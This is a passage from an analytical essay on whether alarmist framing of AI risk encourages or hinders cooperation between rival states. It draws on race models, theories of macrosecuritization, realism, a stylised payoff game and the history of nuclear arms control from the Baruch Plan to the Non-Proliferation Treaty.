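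A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster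 is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

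Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it drops its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and maximum enmity, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

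These results support the critics on hostility more clearly than on secrecy. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row of the table. Between moderate rivals, hiding capabilities raises the risk from 42% to 56%. Between bitter rivals it makes no difference in this example, and if skill matters more (μ = 2), secrecy lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can obstruct the trust an agreement needs, but the formulas do not include trust.

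The model also offers some support for humanity securitization. It defines enmity as the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a government values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that its enmity is 0.5. If it comes to believe that a disaster would be far worse, say −100, its enmity falls to 0.25 even though it likes the rival no better. With public capabilities, the risk in the two-team example then drops from 42% to 23%. Greater fear of the rival's victory has the opposite effect, raising enmity.

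The percentages are not forecasts. The model's teams choose once, have the same level of enmity and know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. They cannot sign a treaty, admit an inspector or wait to see whether a rival slows down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as unequal enmities and uncertain information. For the argument about framing, the main gap is that the model leaves out communication. Enmity is fixed in advance, so the model can show what would follow if rhetoric made rivals more hostile, but not whether rhetoric has that effect.

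### Whether the technology would cause a race anyway

Defenders of emergency framing can reply that governments would race and keep secrets even without emergency rhetoric, because the technology is so valuable. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, partly support this reply. They say an arms race could start merely because the first state to reach superintelligence might dominate the world. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models, so American companies have a commercial reason to hide their methods whether or not anyone in Washington mentions an emergency.

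*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a later model in which a country that trails the leader decides whether to deploy a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is far behind, it holds back unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and it is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Rhetoric might affect the hostility, but it cannot change how far behind the trailing country is.

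Critics can also ask why only one side would be racing if the prize alone were enough to cause a race, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The size of the prize also depends partly on what people say about it. Nobody has built a superintelligence or seen one win a war, so a government has to estimate its military value from forecasts, many of them by people who want the government to act. The commission that asked Congress for a new Manhattan Project in 2024 relied on such forecasts, whereas the designers of the original project had a physical theory of how their weapon would work.

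## Two other views: it depends on who is threatened, or words matter little

Advocates and critics of emergency framing often have different threats in mind. Amodei warned about AI systems, and Anthropic let outside evaluators in. The commission that advises Congress on China warned about a rival and asked for a new Manhattan Project. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, theorized that alarm could help or prevent cooperation between rivals, depending on whether people came to fear for humanity or for their nation. Realists, who explain international politics by power and distrust, doubt that the words matter much in either case.

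### Sears on why great powers fail to act

After proposing "existential security" in 2020, Sears began asking why governments so rarely act on dangers to all humankind. Lecavalier (2023) describes Sears's work as an attempt to understand why great powers do or don't cooperate on man-made threats such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI. Sears gives his main answer in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022.

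Sears, too, thought the outcome depended on the great powers. He saw two narratives competing within each of them. In humanity securitization, safety lies in mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty, while in national securitization it lies in military strength and a favourable balance of power. If the great powers come to believe the humanity narrative, they have room to agree. If the national narrative prevails, each fears its rival more than the shared danger and puts its own power first, which Sears called macrosecuritization failure.

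He named three conditions that influence which story wins:

- **The distribution of power.** Governments can worry about a common danger more easily when the balance between them is stable. When it is shifting, each worries about its position.
- **Domestic actors.** Scientists, generals, officials and companies all try to persuade the government, and they differ in influence and in what they stand to gain.
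- **Leaders' beliefs.** A president may sincerely think that the rival is the greater danger, or that the technology is.

In 2026, the balance of power seems to favour treating AI as a threat to the nation rather than to humanity, since Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones. Domestic actors are divided. Some company staff are asking for ways to pace progress, while some investors warn of Chinese dominance. The beliefs of Chinese leaders matter as much as those of American ones, and Beijing is already familiar with talk of threats to humanity. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces how the People's Republic has aligned itself with global security talk about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate. But a government can join in such talk without accepting any limit on itself.

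Sears tested the theory on three cases. Between 1942 and 1946, scientists and officials tried to put atomic energy under international control, but the effort ended when the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international atomic authority, failed. Between 1968 and 1972, governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons. The third case, AI, begins in 2014. Sears died in March 2023, two months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so his study does not cover how governments responded to the alarms that followed.

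Three detailed cases are also too few to separate the effects of three conditions. If power was shifting, hawkish officials were influential and leaders feared the rival all at once, nobody can tell which of these prevented an agreement. Another problem is that Sears counts a warning of a threat to humanity as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger, so the theory partly assumes the link between failed framing and weak action that it should explain.

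### Futerman's argument against Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke, used Sears's theory in a 2024 essay attacking Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's text. Of the seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humankind, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner claims to be defending the free world and, through it, everyone. Futerman replies that in practice such universalism tends to look like national securitization, as it did in the Cold War.

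Futerman's main criticism is that Aschenbrenner helps to create the emergency he claims to describe. Futerman thinks a government would pay for the huge project Aschenbrenner wants only if it believed the nation's survival depended on it. Without that belief, it might not fund the project, and superintelligence might arrive much later. States would also give up less by pausing than people suppose, because the project is expensive and dangerous and they might never have started it.

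He also doubts that the United States could use a lead to spend several months on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Officials would first have to convince themselves and Congress that supremacy in AI was a matter of survival, and then stop believing it once they had the lead. Security establishments can keep racing without a competitor. Futerman points out that the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed, and that American officials later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when they were not behind.

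This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, but the word counts are weaker support for Futerman's case. Aschenbrenner may mention China so often because he thinks China is the greater danger, and counting words cannot show that he is wrong. If he is right, and a lead would also give researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe, the national story is more accurate, and persuading Americans to fear the technology more than China would be a mistake.

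Futerman's alternative is less ambitious than uniting the world through fear. He thinks governments can adopt technical standards, evaluations, international reports and legal duties through ordinary politics, and that treating AI as a matter of national survival would put these measures at risk. He does think securitization on behalf of humanity would probably be safer in the long run if it succeeded. He has some sympathy for the objection that Aschenbrenner's timetable leaves too little time for it. He has also conceded that Sears's definition is slippery and that effective action is possible even where macrosecuritization fails.

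### A different explanation of failure

Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov, of MGIMO University in Moscow, blame the system of sovereign states itself. *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023) begins with ideas about time. Medieval Christians expected the world to end, and this shared destiny helped to justify empires that claimed authority over everyone. The modern state took shape once people imagined an endless future in which separate countries could keep competing. Early modern England and absolutist France banned apocalyptic prophecy.

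Anyone who warns that humanity might end therefore challenges the state system, intentionally or not, because if all peoples share one fate, it becomes hard to defend each government's right to decide alone. Uchaev and Kvartalnov cite the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which warned of the end of the human race and called for "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, stresses the suffering and illegality of nuclear war more than extinction, and its proposals leave sovereignty largely intact.

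Governments resist this challenge by what Uchaev and Kvartalnov call "eternalization", reinterpreting the danger to fit a world that goes on forever. For example, a strategist may deny that nuclear war would be catastrophic, or a president may promise a technical remedy, as Ronald Reagan did with the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. With AI, a government might trust engineers to solve the safety problem on the way to superintelligence, which would let it acknowledge the danger and carry on.

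Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, apply the idea to the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. The climate case is more useful for comparison with Sears because the Cold War was ending, which makes great-power rivalry a less convincing explanation for what governments failed to do. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, because both governments would still resist any body with authority over them.

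But Uchaev and Kvartalnov judge every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change a failure, whereas Futerman, drawing on Sears, counts nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success. The difference matters for AI because governments that refuse a supranational authority may still accept a treaty between sovereign states, and a modest treaty could be enough if it stopped the most dangerous work. Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failure of grand schemes better than the occasional success of smaller ones.

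### The realist view

Realists think that governments choose policies because of power and distrust, and choose words to fit those policies. According to *International Relations Theory*, structural realists reason that because no authority above states can enforce rules, states have to look after themselves, trust is low, and any other state can be a threat. Mearsheimer, in *International Security @ 50*, describes competition for security among the great powers as endemic since about 1800. Governments have justified that competition in many different terms, which suggests that new language about AI will not end it.

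On this view, emergency language mostly serves policies that governments already wanted. The disputes behind the US-China rivalry, such as the one over Taiwan, also predate any talk about AI, though Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Realists can use Sears's first condition against the theory. If a shifting balance of power both makes the national story popular and starts the arms race, the story may have no effect of its own. To answer this, a defender of the theory would have to compare periods with similar rivalry but different language. Realists, in turn, have to explain why rivals cooperate at some times and not at others while the rivalry continues. They can usually find a change in power or interests that fits, but the explanation is weak if they look for that change only after they know the outcome.

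Realism does not always lead to pessimism about cooperation. Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Each prefers the stag but may leave because he expects someone else to. Jervis thought states were more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when they would suffer greatly if neither side cooperated, and when each expected the other to cooperate.

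Expectations are the hardest of these to change. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* defines a state as trustworthy if its best response to cooperation is to cooperate. Two trustworthy governments may still race if neither is sure that the other is trustworthy, or if each suspects that the other is unsure of it. Offensive realists, who expect states to seek as much power as they can, see such suspicions as a reason to doubt that cooperation is possible.

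Katzke and Futerman start from the realist assumptions behind the case for racing but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that each state would prefer joint restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, which they call a trust dilemma. They propose verification as the remedy and think it would be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell.

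Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, also connects the two ways of thinking, arguing that a state that ignores threats to civilization fails at national security too, since it would not survive civilization's collapse. But Lewis-Jones thinks the main solution is to restore relations between the great powers, so a change of language would not be enough by itself.

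### An illustration with invented payoffs

A small game shows how framing could matter if leaders believed it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes mean anything.

Two rival states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If either races, both suffer an expected shared loss *S*, which combines the likelihood of a disaster with its severity. A state that holds back while its rival races also suffers *D*, the extra loss from being behind. Each cell shows the payoff to the state making the choice.

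| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −*D* − *S* |
| Race | 5 − *S* | 1 − *S* |

Joint restraint is stable only if neither state gains by racing alone, which requires 3 ≥ 5 − *S*, or *S* ≥ 2. If *S* is smaller, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe.

When *S* is above 2, the choice depends on trust. If the rival holds back, a state gains *S* − 2 by holding back too. If the rival races, a state that holds back loses 1 + *D* compared with racing. Let *p* be the probability, in a state's own estimate, that its rival will hold back. The state should hold back if *p*(*S* − 2) is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 + *D*), which simplifies to:

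*p* > (1 + *D*) / (*S* − 1 + *D*)

| Shared loss *S* | Extra loss from being behind *D* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | above 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 | above 3/4 |

Suppose a scientist persuades a government that the shared loss is 4 rather than 3. The government can now justify holding back if it thinks its rival is just over one-third likely to do the same, where before it needed better than even odds. If a general then persuades the government that falling behind would mean an extra loss of 5, it needs odds better than three in four, so it is harder to reassure than it was at the start. The scientist would have to convince it that *S* was 8 to bring the requirement back down to one-half. In this game, restraint requires less trust when the shared danger is stressed and more when the rival is, as Sears would expect.

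Fear of the technology is still not enough to end the race. However large *S* is, a state whose rival races does better by racing too, because the shared loss occurs either way and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. (This would change if a second racer made disaster much more likely.) Both governments also have to be afraid. If Beijing puts *S* at only 1, it gains by racing whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, should race too.

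Realists can accept this arithmetic and still deny that speeches change the numbers. They would say that *D* depends on what the rival could do with superintelligence, and *p* on how the rival has behaved and whether anyone can check what it does. A warning may also backfire. Suppose Beijing puts *S* at 3 and *D* at 0, and thinks Washington is 60% likely to hold back, which is enough for restraint. An American warning convinces Beijing that *S* is 4 but also makes it suspect a trick, so it lowers its estimate to 30%. Restraint now requires more than a one-third chance that Washington will hold back, so Beijing races, even though it fears the technology more than before.

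Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a more detailed game between a leading state and a lagging one. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think losing control would be bad enough, pausing serves each one's own interest. That threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, much as it is when *D* is smaller in the invented game. In what they call the Trust world, both states prefer a joint pause but fear being exploited. In the Preemption world, typical of near-equal rivals, both race even if they expect ruin. Their game also includes a case missing from the symmetrical example, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

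Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert statements and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. This is weak evidence about the players in their game, who are governments, and American public opinion is little guide to what Chinese leaders believe.

Simple games also leave out much of how states deal with one another. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that better models of how states enforce agreements would explain more. Governments can watch each other, punish cheating and take small steps before large ones, so they may need less trust at first than if they had to make a single, irrevocable choice.

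### Where the four views part

The four views lead to different expectations on five questions, which history and the recent record of AI diplomacy can partly answer.

1. **Do binding limits need an emergency?** Advocates of alarm think ordinary politics is too slow to produce them. Critics expect limits made through ordinary politics to be better and to last longer. Sears's theory implies that for threats to humanity, the great powers have to accept that humanity is in danger. Realists expect limits when they suit the strongest states, whether or not anyone is alarmed.
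2. **Does alarm make governments accept inspection?** It should if frightened leaders come to see the loss of secrets as a minor cost. Critics expect the same fear to make them guard their laboratories more closely. If Sears is right, leaders who fear the technology will be readier to let a rival's inspectors in than leaders who fear the rival. A realist would look at what the inspectors might learn.
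3. **Does alarm bring AI developers closer to defence establishments?** Aschenbrenner wants it to, and critics worry that safety standards will fall as a result. Sears's theory suggests that warnings about a rival would have this effect much more than warnings about AI itself. Realists think armed forces would seek out a valuable technology in any case.
4. **What happens to the sharing of safety research across borders?** A common danger gives scientists and governments a reason to share what they know. Critics expect officials to classify it, and Sears's theory would lead one to expect this mainly when they see the other country as the threat. For realists, the question is whether the research would also help the rival to build stronger systems.
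5. **How much do words matter beside the rivalry between the United States and China?** If framing has an effect of its own, cooperation should sometimes change when leaders describe the danger differently, even though the rivalry has not eased or worsened. Realists expect cooperation to follow the rivalry, and the language to change along with it.

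## Nuclear weapons: what alarm achieved and prevented, 1945–1968

Nuclear weapons offer the closest historical test of the four views. In the first years after Hiroshima, scientists and statesmen warned that civilization might not survive, but the great powers agreed on no limits. Between 1954 and 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements while building tens of thousands of warheads.

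### Warnings from inside the bomb project

The first warnings were secret. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could set off an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for controlling the bomb between July 1944 and June 1946, the first from Bohr and the second from Bush and Conant.

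In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they knew of a grave danger to the United States and to every other nation, of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They pictured Pearl Harbor magnified a thousand times and repeated in every major American city. They appealed to both the nation and humanity, and saw no conflict between the two, because they thought only an international agreement could protect Americans.

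Franck and colleagues reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. They argued that secrecy would fail because foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and Russian ones could retrace the American work within a few years. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not bring safety, because a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. Herz described this general problem as the security dilemma five years later. Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

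The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that Russia would dread nuclear war as much as anyone, and that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. If the United States revealed the bomb by destroying a Japanese city without warning, other governments would find it hard to believe its later calls to abolish the weapon. The report proposed instead exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

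Hardly anyone read this warning. Officials stamped it secret, and military censors inked out some of its sentences. Five days later a panel of scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the bomb, said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In August American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An earlier alarm had been far more effective. Franck and colleagues recalled that American scientists had pushed for the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. That fear led to a working weapon in a few years.

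### The plan that reached the United Nations

After Hiroshima the warnings became public and changed official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb, an idea that would normally have looked naive. They attribute this partly to fear of the weapon and partly to the war, which had left people feeling that ordinary politics had failed. Nuclear scientists also had new prestige and formed organizations to press for international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

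Even at this hopeful stage, fear was not the only motive for cooperation. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had taken a hard line with Moscow, but he turned to cooperation after he found that having the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

In March 1946 a group of experts led by Oppenheimer produced the most detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They did not believe that inspectors alone could make control work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, acknowledged that passing on American knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb.

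Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch rewrote it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered him five days later. Zaidi and Dafoe summarize the three plans, which differ as follows:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | An international authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, but private firms keep mining and refining | Countries keep it, but may not make or use atomic weapons |
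| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the authority exists | Given up once controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | A balance of plants among countries limits the damage | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal where its uranium was while the United States gave up little, and the United States could then have abandoned the process and kept the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's terms were just as lopsided in the Soviet Union's favor, since the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

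"We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the commission, in the text that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. He used this danger to justify an exception to the United Nations Charter, which let any of the five great powers veto punishment. Baruch wanted no veto for countries that broke their promises about the bomb, because "to delay may be to die". His speech closely fits securitization theory, since he described a threat to all peoples and then demanded that a rule be suspended. But the veto also protected the Soviet Union in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority, so the measure Baruch presented as necessary for everyone's survival would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union most.

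In the same speech, Baruch said that a country needed more than words to reassure it before it gave up a winning weapon. He said the United States would explain enough for delegates to understand its proposals, and would disclose more only after a treaty was in force. A week later The Spectator (1946) called for "a truce to great speeches" and a close factual study as the basis for practical plans for control.

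### Secrecy becomes law

While the commission was meeting, Congress finished work on a secrecy law, the McMahon bill. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, two weeks before Baruch spoke, and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman signed it on 1 August. Baruch mentioned the bill near the end of his speech, when he offered delegates a Senate committee's pamphlet as useful background.

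Early versions of the 1946 US atomic energy bill reflected the Manhattan Project scientists' wish for open research. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how late changes added heavy punishments for sharing secrets. Under the US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, "restricted data" covered information on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Government contractors could give someone access only after the Federal Bureau of Investigation had checked that person's character, associations and loyalty.

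The Act also barred officials from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation, allies included, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress made no exception for Britain, which had merged its own bomb project into the American one during the war. Britain restarted its project and tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress first allowed limited sharing of restricted data with other nations in *Public Law 235* (1951).

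This law only partly supports the critics of emergency framing. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* traces the 1946 controls to the Manhattan Project, whose rigid secrecy Congress continued in peacetime. Public alarm about the danger to humanity therefore did not create the secrecy, but it did not end it either, although scientists warned repeatedly that secrecy would lead to an arms race. Events outside the debate probably also pushed Congress toward secrecy. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada made headlines in February 1946, and Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their deadline for leaving.

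Congress did leave room for international control. A later treaty would override the Act, and officials could start sharing industrial information once safeguards worked. But other governments had little reason to accept safeguards designed by a country that would tell them so little in the meantime. Secrecy also failed to keep out the main rival, the Soviet Union. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies had already got through the Manhattan Project's security.

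### Whether any plan could have succeeded

Realists can reply that the framing made no difference, because Stalin was going to build a bomb anyway. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show how closely they managed the Soviet position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. Soviet leaders evidently felt some pressure to sound cooperative, but Holloway doubts that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb,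 and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

The US government was hardly more committed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, adds that American conventional forces were demobilizing fast and that officials saw the bomb as a counter to Soviet troops in Europe. In December the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it had failed by early 1947.

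Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to bring about the failure. The evidence supports them, though Gromyko's recollection is weaker than it looks because he was speaking with hindsight, and Stalin's crash programme does not show that he would have rejected an approach in 1944, before the bomb had destroyed two cities. But the bombing was an American action, so even this possibility of a different outcome owes little to how anyone framed the danger.

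The two American plans, from Oppenheimer's group and from Baruch, both warned of catastrophe but proposed very different terms. Alarm helped make international control official policy, but it did not settle who would have to go first, and each government drafted terms that protected itself. Sears counted this as a case in which fear of a threat to the nation outweighed fear of a threat to humanity. That describes 1946 well, though there was a good deal of evidence for the national threat, including the spies and the troops.

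### More warheads and more agreements

Talk of human survival continued after the plan failed. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, argues that people who thought survival required a new world political order dominated the nuclear debate from about 1945 to 1960. They were most prominent before governments had built large arsenals. In the decades that followed, attention shifted to how many weapons a country needed to deter an attack and what those weapons should be prepared to do, and the idea of a new world order came to have little influence on the policy of the nuclear states.

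The number of warheads rose under both kinds of thinking. The American figures below come from the US government's declassified stockpile count. The Soviet ones are estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The figures are rounded in every row but the first.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Baruch's plan fails |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | Cuban missile crisis |
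| 1968 | 29,600 | 9,400 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |

Between 1962 and 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a partial ban on nuclear tests and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limited how many warheads either country could have. Over the same six years the Soviet stockpile almost tripled. The American stockpile passed 31,000 and then began to fall, mainly because the armed forces were retiring older weapons.

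### Fallout and protest

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was far more powerful than its designers expected, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a test-ban petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. By then parents in many countries were worried about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that cows passed into milk.

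The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives protest much of the credit for governments' restraint. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty, which makes public pressure a plausible reason. This alarm also differed from Baruch's. People feared that tests already under way would make their own children ill, and ordinary politics could handle that as a public health issue.

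The moratorium also shows how little that alarm could do once the rivalry worsened. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. Fear of fallout had not faded, and protests grew after testing resumed. Worsening relations between Washington and Moscow explain the moratorium's collapse better than any change in how people described the danger.

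### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The two governments were close to war for thirteen days, until Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Leaders had talked of mutual destruction for years, but during the crisis they thought it might happen that week.

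The Cuban missile crisis best explains why the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev announced his final concession on the radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals. The United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government before the crisis, in April 1962, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. The hotline agreement also required little of either side, since neither had to give up weapons, admit inspectors or reveal anything about its forces.

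Historians disagree more about the test ban, which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

- Kennedy's aides, including Sorensen and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, presented it as a result of Cuba, which had sobered both leaders.
- Wittner gives more weight to the protesters. He quotes Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who credited Pauling and two campaigning groups with moving the president towards a treaty.
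- Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War in Europe, sees it as part of a wider settlement. The Soviet Union came to tolerate the Western presence in Berlin, and West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons of its own.

Protest explains why the treaty banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed those underground. Campaigners had been asking for a ban for nine years, so protest does not explain the timing very well. The Cuban missile crisis and the calmer situation in Berlin came just before the agreement and probably made it possible for leaders to give the campaigners part of what they wanted. Leaving out underground tests also let negotiators avoid a long dispute over how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need.

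Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963 is the best evidence that words helped. He reminded his audience that Americans and Russians "all breathe the same air" and asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. He also promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, whereas Baruch had spoken for humanity while demanding that Moscow give up its veto. Khrushchev praised the speech, and negotiators finished the treaty in under two weeks that July. But the speech also announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks, so it cannot have persuaded him to hold them. At most it made the bargaining easier and prepared Americans to accept the result.

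The alarm over Cuba encouraged the arms race too. After the crisis a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union then built missiles quickly, though some of those programmes had begun earlier. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the test ban on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

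### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, was the first worldwide agreement to set a binding limit on who could have nuclear weapons, with inspectors to check compliance. Ireland had proposed such an agreement at the United Nations in 1958. The treaty's opening refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind". Such language had been available since 1945, so it does not explain why the superpowers acted on it in the 1960s.

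A settled balance of power helps explain the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The Baruch Plan had looked to Moscow like a way of locking in an American monopoly. By the mid-1960s that monopoly was gone, and each side could do terrible damage to the other whatever they agreed. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in October 1964, and neither superpower wanted West Germany to be next. The historian Francis Gavin stresses how hard Washington worked to stop both its allies and its enemies from getting the bomb, an effort it saw as serving its own power. Moscow's main objection in the treaty talks was to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that included West Germans. Negotiations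 moved quickly after President Johnson let the plan lapse.

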